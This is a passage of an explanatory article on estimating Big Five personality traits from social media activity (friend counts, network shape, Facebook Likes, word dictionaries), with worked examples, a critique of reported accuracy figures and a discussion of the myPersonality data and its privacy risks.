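# Inferring Personality Traits from Social Media Activity with Machine Learning, and the Privacy Risks

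## What are personality traits, and how can a computer learn to estimate them?

Personality inference from social media means estimating a person's character from what they do online. Researchers give volunteers a personality test and look for statistical links between their scores and their activity, such as how often they post or which Facebook pages they "Like". They then use a model of those links to estimate scores for people who never took the test. A score estimated this way is called an inferred trait. The data used is called a digital footprint, the record that someone's online activity leaves whether or not they meant to publish it. *Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025), a survey, dates the field's beginning to 2005. Besides posts and Likes, researchers have since tried photographs, phone logs and card payments.

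### The Big Five

A personality trait is a general tendency in how someone behaves and feels. Psychologists have reached something close to a consensus that five traits cover most of the ground, and the standard model, the Big Five, gives each person a score on every one of them:

- Openness: a taste for new ideas and experiences. A high scorer orders the dish they have never heard of.
- Conscientiousness: self-discipline and order. A high scorer pays the bill on the day it arrives.
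- Extraversion: sociability and energy in company. A high scorer goes to a wedding knowing nobody and leaves with five phone numbers.
- Agreeableness: trust and concern for others. A high scorer assumes that the colleague who missed the deadline had a good reason.
- Neuroticism: proneness to stress and worry. A high scorer lies awake over a text message that got no reply.

Traits are tendencies, and everyone sometimes departs from them. Dan McAdams, a personality psychologist at Northwestern University, notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Skeptical ‘Deep Dive’ on the Myers-Briggs Test* that someone more extraverted than 95% of people still spends some Sundays at home with a book. But the effects of these tendencies accumulate over a lifetime. McAdams cites links with divorce, happiness and length of life, and compares low conscientiousness to high cholesterol, which raises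 a risk without making the outcome certain. The model may not fit all cultures equally well. According to *Twenty Years of Personality Computing*, some researchers find little support for openness in Chinese, Japanese and Philippine samples, and some find a sixth factor.

### How a questionnaire yields a score

Nobody can observe a trait directly, so psychologists ask people how well a set of statements describes them. The Mini-IPIP, which Donnellan and colleagues presented in *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006), has 20 such statements, four per trait. They come from the International Personality Item Pool, a public collection of questionnaire items.

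Ruth, an invented social media user, answers four extraversion items from the IPIP on a scale from "very inaccurate" (1 point) to "very accurate" (5 points). She picks the middle option for "Am the life of the party" (3 points) and "moderately accurate" for "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" (4 points). Agreeing with the other two items indicates introversion, so their scoring is reversed. She rates "Don't talk a lot" as moderately inaccurate, which earns 4 points instead of 2, and picks the middle option for "Keep in the background", which earns 3. Her total is 14 on a scale from 4 to 20, an average of 3.5 per item.

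That 3.5 is Ruth's self-reported label, the number a model will later be trained to predict. People slant their answers to look good, and the same person can score differently a month later. This second problem, reliability, matters a great deal for judging accuracy. A model trained on such labels can at best learn to predict how people would have answered.

The questionnaire can't settle whether Ruth is an extravert, because its scores run on a continuum. When Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka gave personality tests to 559 American adults for the website ClearerThinking.org, scores on most traits formed roughly a bell curve, with most people near the middle and no gap separating two groups. Calling Ruth an extravert therefore requires a cut-off. With a cut-off of 3.4, she is an extravert, but if she had marked a single answer one notch lower, she would have scored 3.25 and counted as an introvert.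 McAdams compares this to calling everyone who is five foot nine short and everyone who is five foot ten tall.

### Why psychologists distrust Myers-Briggs types

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), the best-known personality test in the world, sorts people into one of two categories on each of four scales: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Each person gets one letter from each pair, and the four letters together make one of 16 types. Isabel Myers and her mother developed the test from the ideas of Carl Jung.

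People near the middle of an MBTI scale can easily get a different letter when they retake the test. Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui (2026), in *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, cite research in which only 47% of people received the same four letters after five weeks. Ferretti and colleagues asked participants about some 40 life outcomes, such as exercise and close friendships, and found that Big Five scores predicted them twice as accurately as types from an MBTI-style test, which they wrote themselves because the official one is proprietary. Part of the gap arises because the MBTI has no counterpart to neuroticism. Dropping neuroticism from the Big Five cut its accuracy by 22%.

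McAdams's further claim that only the extraversion pair has any psychological reality looks too strong. In the data of Ferretti and colleagues, intuition correlated with openness and feeling with agreeableness, and using people's numerical scores instead of the letters improved predictions substantially. Much of the trouble seems to come from converting the scores into letters.

Computer scientists use the types anyway because the labels are easy to collect. Enthusiasts announce their type in profiles and forums, where researchers can also gather their posts, but the resulting labels are poor. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?*, had three trained annotators read 286 samples from three widely used datasets and assign types afresh. They judged 29.58% of the original labels wrong. That figure is uncertain because it counts disagreements between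 writers and readers, and the readers agreed with one another only moderately. (Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ran from 0.46 to 0.55.) A clearer defect is that many posts mention the writer's own type, a problem that Li and colleagues put at 31% in one popular dataset. A model trained on those posts can score well just by finding the type's name in the text.

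### Training and testing a model

Suppose Ruth is one of 1,000 volunteers who took a Big Five test and let researchers see their accounts. Her label for extraversion is 3.5.

The researchers first turn Ruth's account into features, meaning measurable inputs. She has 200 followers and posts ten times a week. Follower counts are lopsided because a few people have thousands, so analysts usually take the logarithm. The base-10 logarithm of 200 is about 2.3. *Our Twitter Profiles, Our Selves*, by Quercia, Kosinski and colleagues, takes the logarithm of three public counts on Twitter profiles.

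Next they fit a model. In the simplest case this is a weighted sum, and the computer picks the weights that make the squared gaps between estimates and labels as small as possible across the volunteers. With invented weights the result might be:

estimated extraversion = 2.0 + 0.4 × log(followers) + 0.02 × posts per week

For Ruth, that gives 2.0 + 0.92 + 0.2 = 3.12. Real models use more inputs or a more flexible formula. Quercia and colleagues sorted users into branches and fitted a separate formula for each. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, reduced each user's Facebook Likes to 100 numbers and gave each number a weight.

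A model like Ruth's, which returns a number, performs regression. A model that sorts people into categories, such as extravert and introvert, performs classification, usually by computing a probability for each person and applying a cut-off. Early researchers on personality and text mostly used classification, often with artificial categories made by splitting questionnaire scores at the average or the median.

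Researchers then test the formula on people whose data did not shape it, because a formula fits the people it was built from better than it fits anyone else, and with enough features it can memorize their scores. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the 1,000 volunteers into ten groups of 100, fit the model on nine groups, estimate scores for the tenth, and repeat until every group has been left out once. Ruth's estimate of 3.12 should therefore come from weights fitted to 900 other people. The researchers then compare it with her score of 3.5.

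Two measures summarise how such comparisons turn out. For regression the usual one is the correlation, r. With x as the label and y as the estimate, and a bar marking the average over everyone:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The numerator grows when people with above-average labels also get above-average estimates, and the denominator rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means the points fall exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relation.

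For classification, many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). For extraversion, the AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen extravert a higher score than a randomly chosen introvert. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a model that always ranks such pairs correctly gets 1.

Finally, the researchers, or whoever obtains the model, run it on strangers. Ruth's brother has never taken a personality test. He has 1,000 followers and posts five times a week, so the formula gives 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 3.3. He is a non-discloser, someone who has never revealed the trait to whoever infers it, and there is no label to check the estimate against.

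Cross-validation only partly shows whether a model will work for people outside a study, because the people researchers hold back for testing are volunteers too. Participants in the 2013 Likes study were Americans who had installed a quiz app. Their average age was 25.6, and 62% were women. The 335 Twitter users Quercia and colleagues studied were more active than Twitter users in general. A good test result applies to strangers who resemble these groups, and it may or may not hold for a sixty-year-old who logs in twice a month.

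### The myPersonality app

Labels are the hardest part to obtain, and for years the main source was one Facebook quiz. In the summer of 2007, David Stillwell, who was about to start a doctorate in psychology, put a personality questionnaire on Facebook for his 50 friends. According to *myPersonality Project website* (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015), friends of friends joined in, and soon thousands of people were taking part every day. Michal Kosinski, then a graduate student at Cambridge, joined the project in 2009. The app didn't pay users, who took part to get feedback on their scores. This gave them some reason to answer honestly, and the app filtered out responses that looked random or inattentive.

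Test takers shared their Facebook profile data only if they agreed to a consent statement and then confirmed in a Facebook pop-up. Quercia and colleagues put the share who consented at around 40% in 2011, and Stillwell and Kosinski give the same figure. Six million people had taken a questionnaire by 2012, when the pair closed the app because they lacked time to maintain it, so roughly 2.4 million would have consented.

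The data remained in use after the app closed. Stillwell and Kosinski shared anonymised records for non-commercial research with other academics, who published more than 100 papers. A small anonymised portion became a public benchmark for a 2013 workshop on personality recognition. In April 2018 the two men learned that a professor with access had put the login details in a file for students on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where anyone could find them. They closed the account and, the same month, stopped sharing the data altogether, citing the burden of vetting projects and complying with regulations.

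By then Facebook was auditing apps after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had acquired Facebook users' data through a different quiz. Facebook suspended myPersonality that spring and banned it in August. In *An Update on Our App Investigation* (2018), Facebook vice president Ime Archibong wrote that the company banned the app because its makers had refused an audit and had shared information with researchers and companies under "only limited protections". Facebook notified about four million people. According to Fortune (2018), Stillwell called the ban "nonsensical" because the app had been out of use since July 2012.

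Facebook and myPersonality's creators disagree about whether companies received user data. Stillwell and Kosinski maintain that they never shared any user's data for a commercial purpose, and Archibong named no company that had received any. The creators also say they collected no data from users' friends, and Facebook had found no evidence that they did. Aleksandr Kogan, the academic who worked with Cambridge Analytica, did have myPersonality data for university projects in 2013 and 2014. The University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre's *Statement on politics* reports formal assurances from Kogan that none of it went to Cambridge Analytica's parent company, but outsiders have little to check those assurances against.

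### Recorded data and predicted information

The consent that myPersonality collected covered its volunteers, but could not cover the people on whom someone might later use a model trained on them. In their 2013 study, Kosinski and colleagues distinguished between data that are actually recorded and information that can be statistically predicted from those records, even when the person has chosen not to reveal it. For example, the 1,000 followers and five weekly posts of Ruth's brother are recorded, while his extraversion score of 3.3 is a prediction that didn't exist until somebody ran the formula.

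Some predictions about people are more obviously risky than an estimate of their extraversion. Kosinski and colleagues describe a large American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them well-timed offers. A customer knew that the shop had a record of her purchases, but she may have told no one she was pregnant, and vouchers for maternity clothes could reveal it to her family. The prediction could also be wrong, and in a family that would not accept a pregnancy, a mistaken prediction could put her in the same danger as a correct one.

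## What do posting frequency and friendship networks reveal?

The easiest records to collect about someone online are counts, such as how many friends they have, how often they post and how many groups they have joined. These counts don't show what a person wrote, but researchers have found that they carry some information about personality, mostly about extraversion.

### The counts, and why extraversion should show in them

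Researchers have counted people's Facebook friends, status updates, posts on their walls (the message boards on their profile pages), group memberships, events attended, photos uploaded and the times other users tagged them in photos. Twitter (now X) profiles showed how many followers an account had, how many accounts it followed, and how many reading lists other users had added it to (its "listed" count).

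Extraversion is the obvious trait to look for in friend counts because extraverts tend to seek company and will probably send more friend requests. Agreeableness is harder to infer this way, since an agreeable person may have thirty friends or three hundred, and the count doesn't measure how kindly they treat them. Counts may also be harder to fake than content. *Manifestations of user personality in website choice and behaviour on online social networks* (Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2013) suggests that people manage their image through what they post and which pages they Like, and pay less attention to how often they post or Like.

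Their study is a very large test of the idea. It covers more than 354,000 American Facebook users who had taken a 100-item Big Five questionnaire through myPersonality, although not every count was available for every user. Most counts grow with time, so the researchers divided them by the number of months each person had been active. They found these correlations (a dash means they listed none):

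| Count | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | 0.18 | – | – | – |
| Status updates | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | – |
| Groups | 0.08 | – | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| Events | 0.08 | – | – | – |
| Number of Likes | – | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.11 |

Agreeableness had no significant correlation with any count.

The correlations are in the expected direction but weak. If friend counts and extraversion correlate at 0.18, then among the half of users with the most friends, roughly 56 in 100 belong to the more extraverted half, compared with 50 by chance. The data also come from Facebook before 2012, from users whose average age was about 24.

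Extraversion and neuroticism don't rise or fall steadily with number of friends. In *Personality and Patterns of Facebook Usage*, Bachrach, Kosinski and colleagues (2012) sorted about 180,000 myPersonality profiles into ten groups by friend count. Extraversion rose with friend count only in the upper half of the groups. People with about 30 friends were on average more extraverted than people with somewhat more, probably because many of them had just joined or had abandoned their accounts. A low count can therefore reflect how new or inactive an account is more than its owner's personality. Neuroticism rose until about 200 friends and then fell.

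Weak correlations also explain why early studies contradicted one another. A study of 97 students, most of them women on the same course, found that extraverts joined more groups but had no more friends. A study of 237 students in Israel found that extraverts had more friends but joined no more groups. Kosinski and colleagues attributed the conflict to small samples, and the arithmetic supports this. With 97 people, a correlation must reach about 0.20 to pass the usual significance test, so a study of that size will miss a true correlation of 0.18 more than half the time. With 237 people the threshold is about 0.13, still well above the 0.08 correlation for groups.

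Lin, Wang and Sun (2024), in *How big five personality traits influence information sharing on social media*, pooled 27 studies from 15 papers, with 31,969 participants by their count. The standardised coefficient, β, was 0.05 for extraversion, so someone who is one standard deviation more extraverted shares about a twentieth of a standard deviation more. A standard deviation is the typical distance of people's scores from the average. The coefficient was −0.06 for agreeableness and −0.03 for both conscientiousness and neuroticism. For openness it was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

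I would not lean on those figures for posting frequency.

Most of the studies asked people how likely they were to share something instead of counting what they shared. Twelve of the 27 concerned false messages, so the negative coefficient for agreeableness may reflect who passes on false news more than who posts often. About two thirds of the participants (21,314) come from one survey of 20 countries, and the total counts some people more than once because they answered about several kinds of message. The coefficient for neuroticism also differs in sign from the one in the Facebook records, where more neurotic users posted slightly more status updates.

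### Three public counts, and a misleading comparison

Quercia and colleagues studied 335 Twitter users, all myPersonality volunteers who had linked to their Twitter account from their Facebook profile. The logarithm of their follower count correlated at 0.15 with extraversion and −0.19 with neuroticism. For the number of accounts they followed, the correlations were 0.13 and −0.17. How often other users had added them to Twitter lists correlated with openness, at 0.17. Follower count correlated more strongly with age (0.37) than with any personality trait.

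The researchers then trained a model on only these three counts. Twitter still displayed the counts when users protected their tweets, so showing their text only to approved followers did not keep any of the model's inputs private.

Quercia and colleagues measured accuracy by the root-mean-square error (RMSE). With x as the questionnaire score, y as the estimate and n as the number of people:

RMSE = √( Σ(x − y)² / n )

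Quercia and colleagues predicted personality from three public counts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 0.69 for openness, 0.76 for conscientiousness, 0.79 for agreeableness, 0.85 for neuroticism and 0.88 for extraversion. They called this low and compared it with the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict people's film ratings from one to five stars, which a team won in 2009 with an RMSE of 0.8567. They concluded that the three counts predict personality as well as the best recommender systems predict film ratings.

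The conclusion doesn't follow, because a model's error is only informative when compared with the error from guessing without any data about the individuals. Suppose three volunteers have extraversion scores of 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Guessing the average, 3.5, for all of them gives errors of 1, 0 and 1, and an RMSE of √(2/3), or 0.82. That is lower than the model's 0.88, without any data from their accounts.

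Always guessing the average gives an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the scores, so the baseline depends on how widely the scores vary. Film ratings may vary more than trait scores, because a viewer can easily give a film one star or five, while a trait score averages many answers and is seldom near either end of the scale. The same RMSE can therefore be a good result for films and a poor one for traits.

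A correlation can be converted into an improvement over this baseline. The best straight-line prediction from a feature that correlates with a trait at r has this error:

RMSE = standard deviation × √(1 − r²)

Follower count and neuroticism have a correlation of −0.19, so knowing someone's follower count reduces the error in predicting neuroticism by 1.8% (√(1 − 0.0361) = 0.982). For extraversion, the reduction is 1.1%. The model of Quercia and colleagues combined three counts and could fit nonlinear relationships, so it may have done somewhat better, but correlations this small give little reason to expect a large improvement.

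Quercia and colleagues did not report the standard deviations for their volunteers, so the exact baseline is unknown, but *Predicting Personality with Social Media* (Golbeck, Robles and Turner, 2011) gives a rough idea. Its 167 Facebook users had standard deviations of 0.84 for extraversion and 0.60 for openness on the same 1-to-5 scale. On all five traits, guessing the average for that group would have produced a smaller error than the Twitter model produced for Quercia's volunteers. Because the two groups took different questionnaires, the comparison can't prove that the Twitter model was worse than guessing, but it does remove the grounds for calling the model accurate.

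### Facebook predictors against the same baseline

To build their own predictor, Golbeck and colleagues used a Facebook application that gave 279 people a 45-question Big Five test and collected their profiles. They dropped the 112 people who had written fewer than ten words and computed 74 features for each of the remaining 167. These included the number of friends, the length of the lists of favourite books and activities, and the frequency of various kinds of words, calculated from about 43 words per person.

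They reported that their estimates fell within about 11% of the actual scores, which is the average error on a scale from 0 to 1. If scores follow a bell curve, guessing the average score for everyone would be off by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, or about 13% in this group. The estimates were about two percentage points better than this guess.

The correlations between estimates and scores look much better, from 0.48 to 0.65, but a flaw in the test probably inflated them a good deal. Five of the 74 features were themselves predictions, one for each trait, made from a weighted sum of the other features. The researchers appear to have fitted these sums to all 167 people before holding anyone out for cross-validation. If so, the model's inputs for each held-out person already reflected that person's true scores. With 69 weights and only 167 people, such a sum would correlate with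 the scores at about 0.64 even if every feature were random noise. A second algorithm that Golbeck and colleagues tried on the same data reached correlations of only 0.05 to 0.18.

Testing so many features also produces flukes. Neuroticism correlated at 0.184 with the length of a person's last name. Golbeck and colleagues suggested that a lifetime of having their names misspelled makes people anxious, but conceded that the result might be false. Testing some 70 features against five traits at the usual 5% threshold should yield about 17 significant correlations by chance.

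Larger samples avoid this problem, but the reporting can still mislead. Bachrach and colleagues fitted a model to 5,000 people with complete records and reported an R² of 0.33 for extraversion. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a model accounts for, so a third would be impressive. But they had converted the scores to percentiles from 0 to 1, and guessing the middle for everyone would give a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.289. An R² of 0.33 would reduce the RMSE to 0.24, but their model's was 0.27. That is what one would expect if 0.33 were the correlation r, in which case the R² would be 0.11.

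The follow-up by Kosinski and colleagues supports this reading. With 9,515 to 45,565 people per trait, they found cross-validated correlations between predicted and measured scores of 0.31 for extraversion, 0.23 for neuroticism, 0.16 for conscientiousness, 0.11 for openness and 0.05 for agreeableness. For extraversion, the most predictable trait, the error was about 5% lower than if they had guessed the average for everyone. More elaborate algorithms did no better, and the researchers concluded that people with similar profiles differ a great deal in personality. The same counts predicted age much better, with a correlation of 0.50.

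Other teams sorted people into classes, including Ortigosa and colleagues (2014) in *Predicting User Personality by Mining Social Interactions in Facebook*. They collected test results and interaction data from more than 20,000 people through an application called TP2010. Their classifiers started from inputs such as the number of friends and wall posts. The labels came from a 50-item questionnaire based on psychologist Marvin Zuckerman's rival to the Big Five model, whose five traits are impulsive sensation seeking, neuroticism–anxiety, aggression–hostility, sociability and activity. Sociability is close to extraversion, but none of the five corresponds to openness.

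Ortigosa and colleagues describe the accuracy as high, but accuracy depends heavily on where the cut-offs fall. If a researcher divides people into low, medium and high scorers and 60% of them are medium, a program that always predicts "medium" is right 60% of the time. *Predicting User Personality with Social Interactions*, a study of 198 users of the Chinese platform Sina Weibo, also reports high accuracy, and the same caution applies. It used another trait model (dominance, influence, steadiness and compliance), so its results can't be compared directly with the others.

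### What the shape of a friendship network adds

Two people with the same number of friends can have very different networks around them. An ego network consists of one person's contacts and the ties among those contacts. Imagine that Ruth has just five friends on some site: Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan and Eva. Five people can form 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. Ana, Ben and Carla all know one another, which makes three ties, and Dan and Eva know nobody but Ruth. Researchers describe such a network by several features:

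- Size is the number of contacts, here 5.
- Density is the share of possible ties that exist, here 3 out of 10, or 0.3.
- Clustering is the tendency of ties to close into triangles. Take every chain in which one person knows two others, and ask how often those two know each other. In Ruth's network, counting Ruth, 12 of 19 chains close, or 0.63. Had the three ties run in a line, from Ana to Ben to Carla to Dan, density would still be 0.3 but clustering would be 0.5.
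- Position is how central a person is. Seven of the ten pairs of friends can reach each other only through Ruth, which makes her an important go-between.

Density usually falls as a network grows. If Ruth adds a sixth friend who knows none of the others, her friends have 15 possible ties among them but still only three real ones, so density drops to 0.2. In the data of Kosinski and colleagues, the median user had 295 friends and the median density was 0.03. The researchers therefore estimated how density normally changes with size and kept only the part of density that size did not explain.

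Computing these features requires knowing who Ruth's friends are and which of them know each other. Golbeck and colleagues had to query Facebook about one pair at a time, so they checked 2,000 random pairs per user. These connections are between Ruth's friends, and she has no setting that controls whether they are visible.

In *Friends don't Lie*, Staiano, Lepri and colleagues (2012) tested how much such features reveal, using data from phones instead of a social media site. They gave Android phones to 53 people in a residence for married graduate students at an American university and collected data for eight weeks. They built one network from phone calls, another from Bluetooth scans for nearby devices, which each phone ran every five minutes, and a third from a survey in which participants rated how close they were to one another. They then split participants at the median on each Big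 Five trait and trained classifiers to tell high scorers from low scorers.

The best result for extraversion was 80% accuracy, using clustering features from the Bluetooth network, compared with 60% for always guessing the larger class. In a network of 50 people, that difference is about ten people, and 80% was the best of 32 combinations of network and features that the team tried for extraversion alone. In the phone-call network, the same clustering features were 52% accurate, slightly below the 55% baseline. Staiano and colleagues make a fair case that behaviour recorded by phones can be more informative than a survey, but their sample is too small to establish how accurate such a method would be elsewhere.

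### Why the findings conflict

Golbeck and colleagues found that extraverts' Facebook friends were less likely to know each other, with a correlation of −0.224 between extraversion and network density. Staiano and colleagues found the opposite in the Bluetooth network, where extraversion had a correlation of 0.301 with effectively the same measure. With 50 people, a correlation of 0.301 is barely statistically significant, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

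The networks also record different things. A Facebook friend list collects people from school, work and holidays over many years, and an extravert who keeps adding them will have a large, sparse network. Kosinski and colleagues corrected density for network size, which Golbeck and colleagues did not, and they list no significant correlation between density and any trait, although their extraversion model kept density as an input. Bluetooth records who was in the same place. If Ruth invites five neighbours to dinner, all their phones detect one another, and her network becomes dense in an evening. Staiano and colleagues suggest that extraverts bring their close contacts together at gatherings like this.

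The link with neuroticism reverses in a similar way. Twitter users with more followers were less neurotic, while residents with more contacts in the phone-call network were more neurotic (0.257). The phone-call result comes from 44 people and could be due to chance. If it is real, it may be because calling a friend is a way to seek support and attracting followers is not. Older users had more followers on Twitter but fewer friends on Facebook. A model trained on one platform's counts may therefore give misleading results on another.

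The largest network study in this field has a different weakness, its personality labels. Samoilov-Katz, Louzoun and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring individual differences through network topology*, analysed 1,218,319 users of the blogging site LiveJournal and about 7.2 million links between them. They described each blogger by 20 network features, such as the number of links in and out, and closeness, which reflects how few steps separate a blogger from everyone else. No blogger took a personality test. Instead, the researchers assigned 21 popular interests listed on bloggers' profiles to traits, based on earlier research into personality and word use. "Cats" and "movies" counted towards conscientiousness, and "manga", "books" and "computers" towards extraversion.

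Some of these assignments look doubtful. Kosinski and colleagues averaged the questionnaire scores of people who Liked different kinds of websites and found that comics and literature had some of the most introverted audiences. A LiveJournal user who lists manga and books may well be an introvert in the study's sense.

Samoilov-Katz and colleagues merged the Big Five into two broader traits, plasticity (openness and extraversion) and stability (conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism). Interests assigned to plasticity were associated with higher closeness (p = 0.006, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The test compared only 12 interests with 9, so the evidence is weaker than the sample of a million bloggers suggests.

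The classifier reached an average AUC of about 0.73 on interests grouped by trait. It used the 20 network features and the interests of each blogger's direct contacts. People who like manga often befriend others who like manga, so the classifier could do well by guessing a blogger's hobbies from their friends' hobbies. This is a privacy risk even for bloggers who leave the interests section blank, because their friends may have filled theirs in. Whether it also exposes a blogger's personality depends on how well a list of hobbies can replace a personality questionnaire.

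## How are Likes and written posts turned into trait scores?

Counts of friends and groups measure how much people do on a platform. Likes and posts also show what interests them and how they write, which gives a model far more to work with. But there are tens of thousands of pages and words, and each person likes or uses only a few of them, so researchers have to condense these data into a manageable number of features before they can fit a formula like the one for Ruth.

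### How the Likes model works

The best-known method comes from the 2013 study by Kosinski and colleagues, who had the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers from the myPersonality project. It has four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each of the 58,466 users and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, which were mostly Facebook pages. Write 1 where the user Liked the page and 0 everywhere else.
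2. Use singular-value decomposition, explained below, to replace the 55,814 columns with 100 new ones, called components.
3. Fit a linear regression for each trait: estimated trait = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀, where the Cs are a user's scores on the components and the βs are weights.
4. Check the estimates against the questionnaire scores with ten-fold cross-validation.

The average volunteer had 170 Likes, so only about 0.3% of the table's 3.3 billion cells contain a 1. A regression on the raw columns would need 55,814 weights, more than the 54,373 users with personality scores, so it could fit those users' scores exactly and still predict other people's poorly.

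Singular-value decomposition factors the table into three smaller pieces:

table ≈ U × S × Vᵀ

V holds each page's weight on each component, U holds each user's position on each component, and S holds each component's size, which reflects how much of the table it accounts for. Keeping the 100 largest components gives the closest approximation of the table, measured by squared differences, that any 100 components can produce.

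### A toy version with four users

Suppose four of Ruth's friends have Liked some of four pages and have also taken an openness test. The pages and scores are invented.

| | Poetry | Museums | Fishing | Trucks | Openness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4.1 |
| Carla | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Two components are enough to describe this table. Component 1 gives every page a weight of 0.5. A user's score is the sum of the weights of the pages they Liked, so all four people score 1. Component 2 gives Poetry and Museums a weight of 0.5 and Fishing and Trucks a weight of −0.5, so Ana and Ben score 1 while Carla and Dan score −1. (Because the two groups are the same size, other pairs of components would fit equally well. This pair has the roundest numbers.)

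In this example, the scores and weights reproduce the original table exactly. Each cell equals the user's first score times the page's first weight, plus the user's second score times the page's second weight. For Ana and Poetry that gives 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1, and for Ana and Fishing it gives 1 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0. With real data the match is only approximate, because people's tastes don't fall into neat blocks.

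Component 1 is the same for everyone here, so it can't help to predict openness. The regression uses component 2:

estimated openness = 3.5 + 0.8 × component 2

This gives 4.3 for Ana and Ben, and 2.7 for Carla and Dan, which are the averages of the two pairs.

Ruth's brother never took the test and has Liked only Museums. His score on component 2 is 0.5, so his estimate is 3.5 + 0.4 = 3.9. No volunteer Liked Museums without Poetry, but the formula can still estimate his score because it treats both pages as signs of the same taste. If he had Liked nothing, his estimate would be 3.5, the average of the four volunteers.

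Researchers build the components only from data on who Liked what, without using the openness scores. They can therefore reuse the same components to predict anything for which some of the volunteers have labels, such as age, politics or drug use.

### What the Likes predicted

Kosinski and colleagues' estimates from Likes correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or lower for conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. Friend and group counts had reached 0.31 for extraversion but only 0.11 for openness, so Likes improve the estimates most for openness. This is plausible because openness is partly a matter of taste in music, books and ideas, which Likes record directly. Even at a correlation of 0.43, the typical error is only about 10% smaller than it would be if everyone were given the average score.

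The same method predicted age much better, at 0.75, and intelligence about as well as extraversion, at 0.39. For attributes with two categories, the researchers reported an AUC of 0.95 for race (African American or white), 0.93 for gender, 0.88 for sexual orientation among men (gay or straight), 0.85 for political party (Democrat or Republican), and 0.60 for whether a user's parents had stayed together until the user was 21.

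These figures are easy to misread because, in the abstract's wording, the model "correctly discriminates" between gay and straight men in 88% of cases. That figure is the AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen gay man as more likely to be gay than a randomly chosen straight man. It is not the share of men the model labels correctly. Labelling 88% correctly would be worse than calling every man straight, which would be right 95.7% of the time because only 4.3% of the men in the study counted as gay.

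Some of the accuracy in predicting personality from Likes may come from age and gender, which Likes predict very well. For example, women score somewhat higher than men on neuroticism on average, so any page that attracts mostly women helps predict neuroticism, even if it doesn't help predict which women are more neurotic.

### How much each further Like adds

The median user in the study had 68 Likes, far below the average of 170, which a few heavy users pull up. To test how accuracy depends on the number of Likes, the researchers took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and predicted their attributes from random samples of 1 to 300 of those Likes. Even one Like predicted better than guessing, and each additional Like improved accuracy less than the one before.

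The toy example shows why the gains shrink. When Ruth's brother Likes Museums, his estimate moves from 3.5 to 3.9, and if he then Likes Poetry, it moves to 4.3. But if the table had ten pages about the arts, the eighth or ninth would add little information to the first few, because the same people tend to Like all of them. A Like is most informative when it differs from what the person's other Likes suggest.

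### Why Curly Fries predicted intelligence

Kosinski and colleagues list some of the Likes that best predicted each attribute. For high intelligence, these Likes include "Science", "The Colbert Report" (a satirical news programme), "Thunderstorms" and "Curly Fries", although the researchers saw no obvious connection between curly fries and intelligence. For low intelligence, they include "Harley Davidson" and "I Love Being A Mom".

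A regression gives a page a positive weight if the people who Liked it scored above average on a trait, whatever the reason. One possible reason is that pages spread between friends, and friends tend to resemble one another. If a few students at a selective university Liked a joke page about fries and their friends copied them, the page would predict intelligence as long as this group made up most of its audience. The link could disappear once other people found the page.

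Chance may also have played a part. Only 1,350 volunteers had taken the intelligence test, and the most striking Likes were picked from 55,814. The correlation of 0.39 comes from cross-validation, so it is evidence that the model as a whole works, but not that any single page is a reliable predictor.

Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, such as one supporting gay marriage. The predictions relied mostly on popular but weakly informative pages, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Liking "Hello Kitty" was associated with higher openness and lower conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. This matters for privacy because users who look through their own Likes for anything revealing cannot recognise such pages. The links appear only in averages across thousands of other people.

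### Counting words with a dictionary

Written posts pose the same problem as Likes, with words in place of pages. The older solution is to have people sort the words into categories in advance. The most widely used dictionary of this kind is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), whose 2007 version has 64 categories, such as articles, family, anger and the body. Software counts how many of a person's words fall into each category and divides by the total. If Ruth wrote 2,000 words and 30 were on the anger list, her anger feature would be 30 / 2,000, or 1.5%.

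Scoring posts with the LIWC dictionary gives a model a few dozen inputs that a psychologist can interpret. *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013) applied LIWC to the Facebook posts of some 75,000 myPersonality volunteers. People who used more anger words tended to be less agreeable, less conscientious and more neurotic. People who used more articles ("the", "a", "an") tended to be more open, probably because people who use many articles also use many nouns. But about half of the results for openness pointed in the opposite direction from those in an earlier study of 406 bloggers, so dictionary findings don't always carry over from one kind of writing to another.

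Dictionaries also ignore context and leave out anything their makers didn't think of. "Crude" may be an insult in a student essay but a neutral word in a report on oil. LIWC has categories for social words but none for parties, even though writing about parties is one of the clearest signs of extraversion.

### Letting the data choose the words

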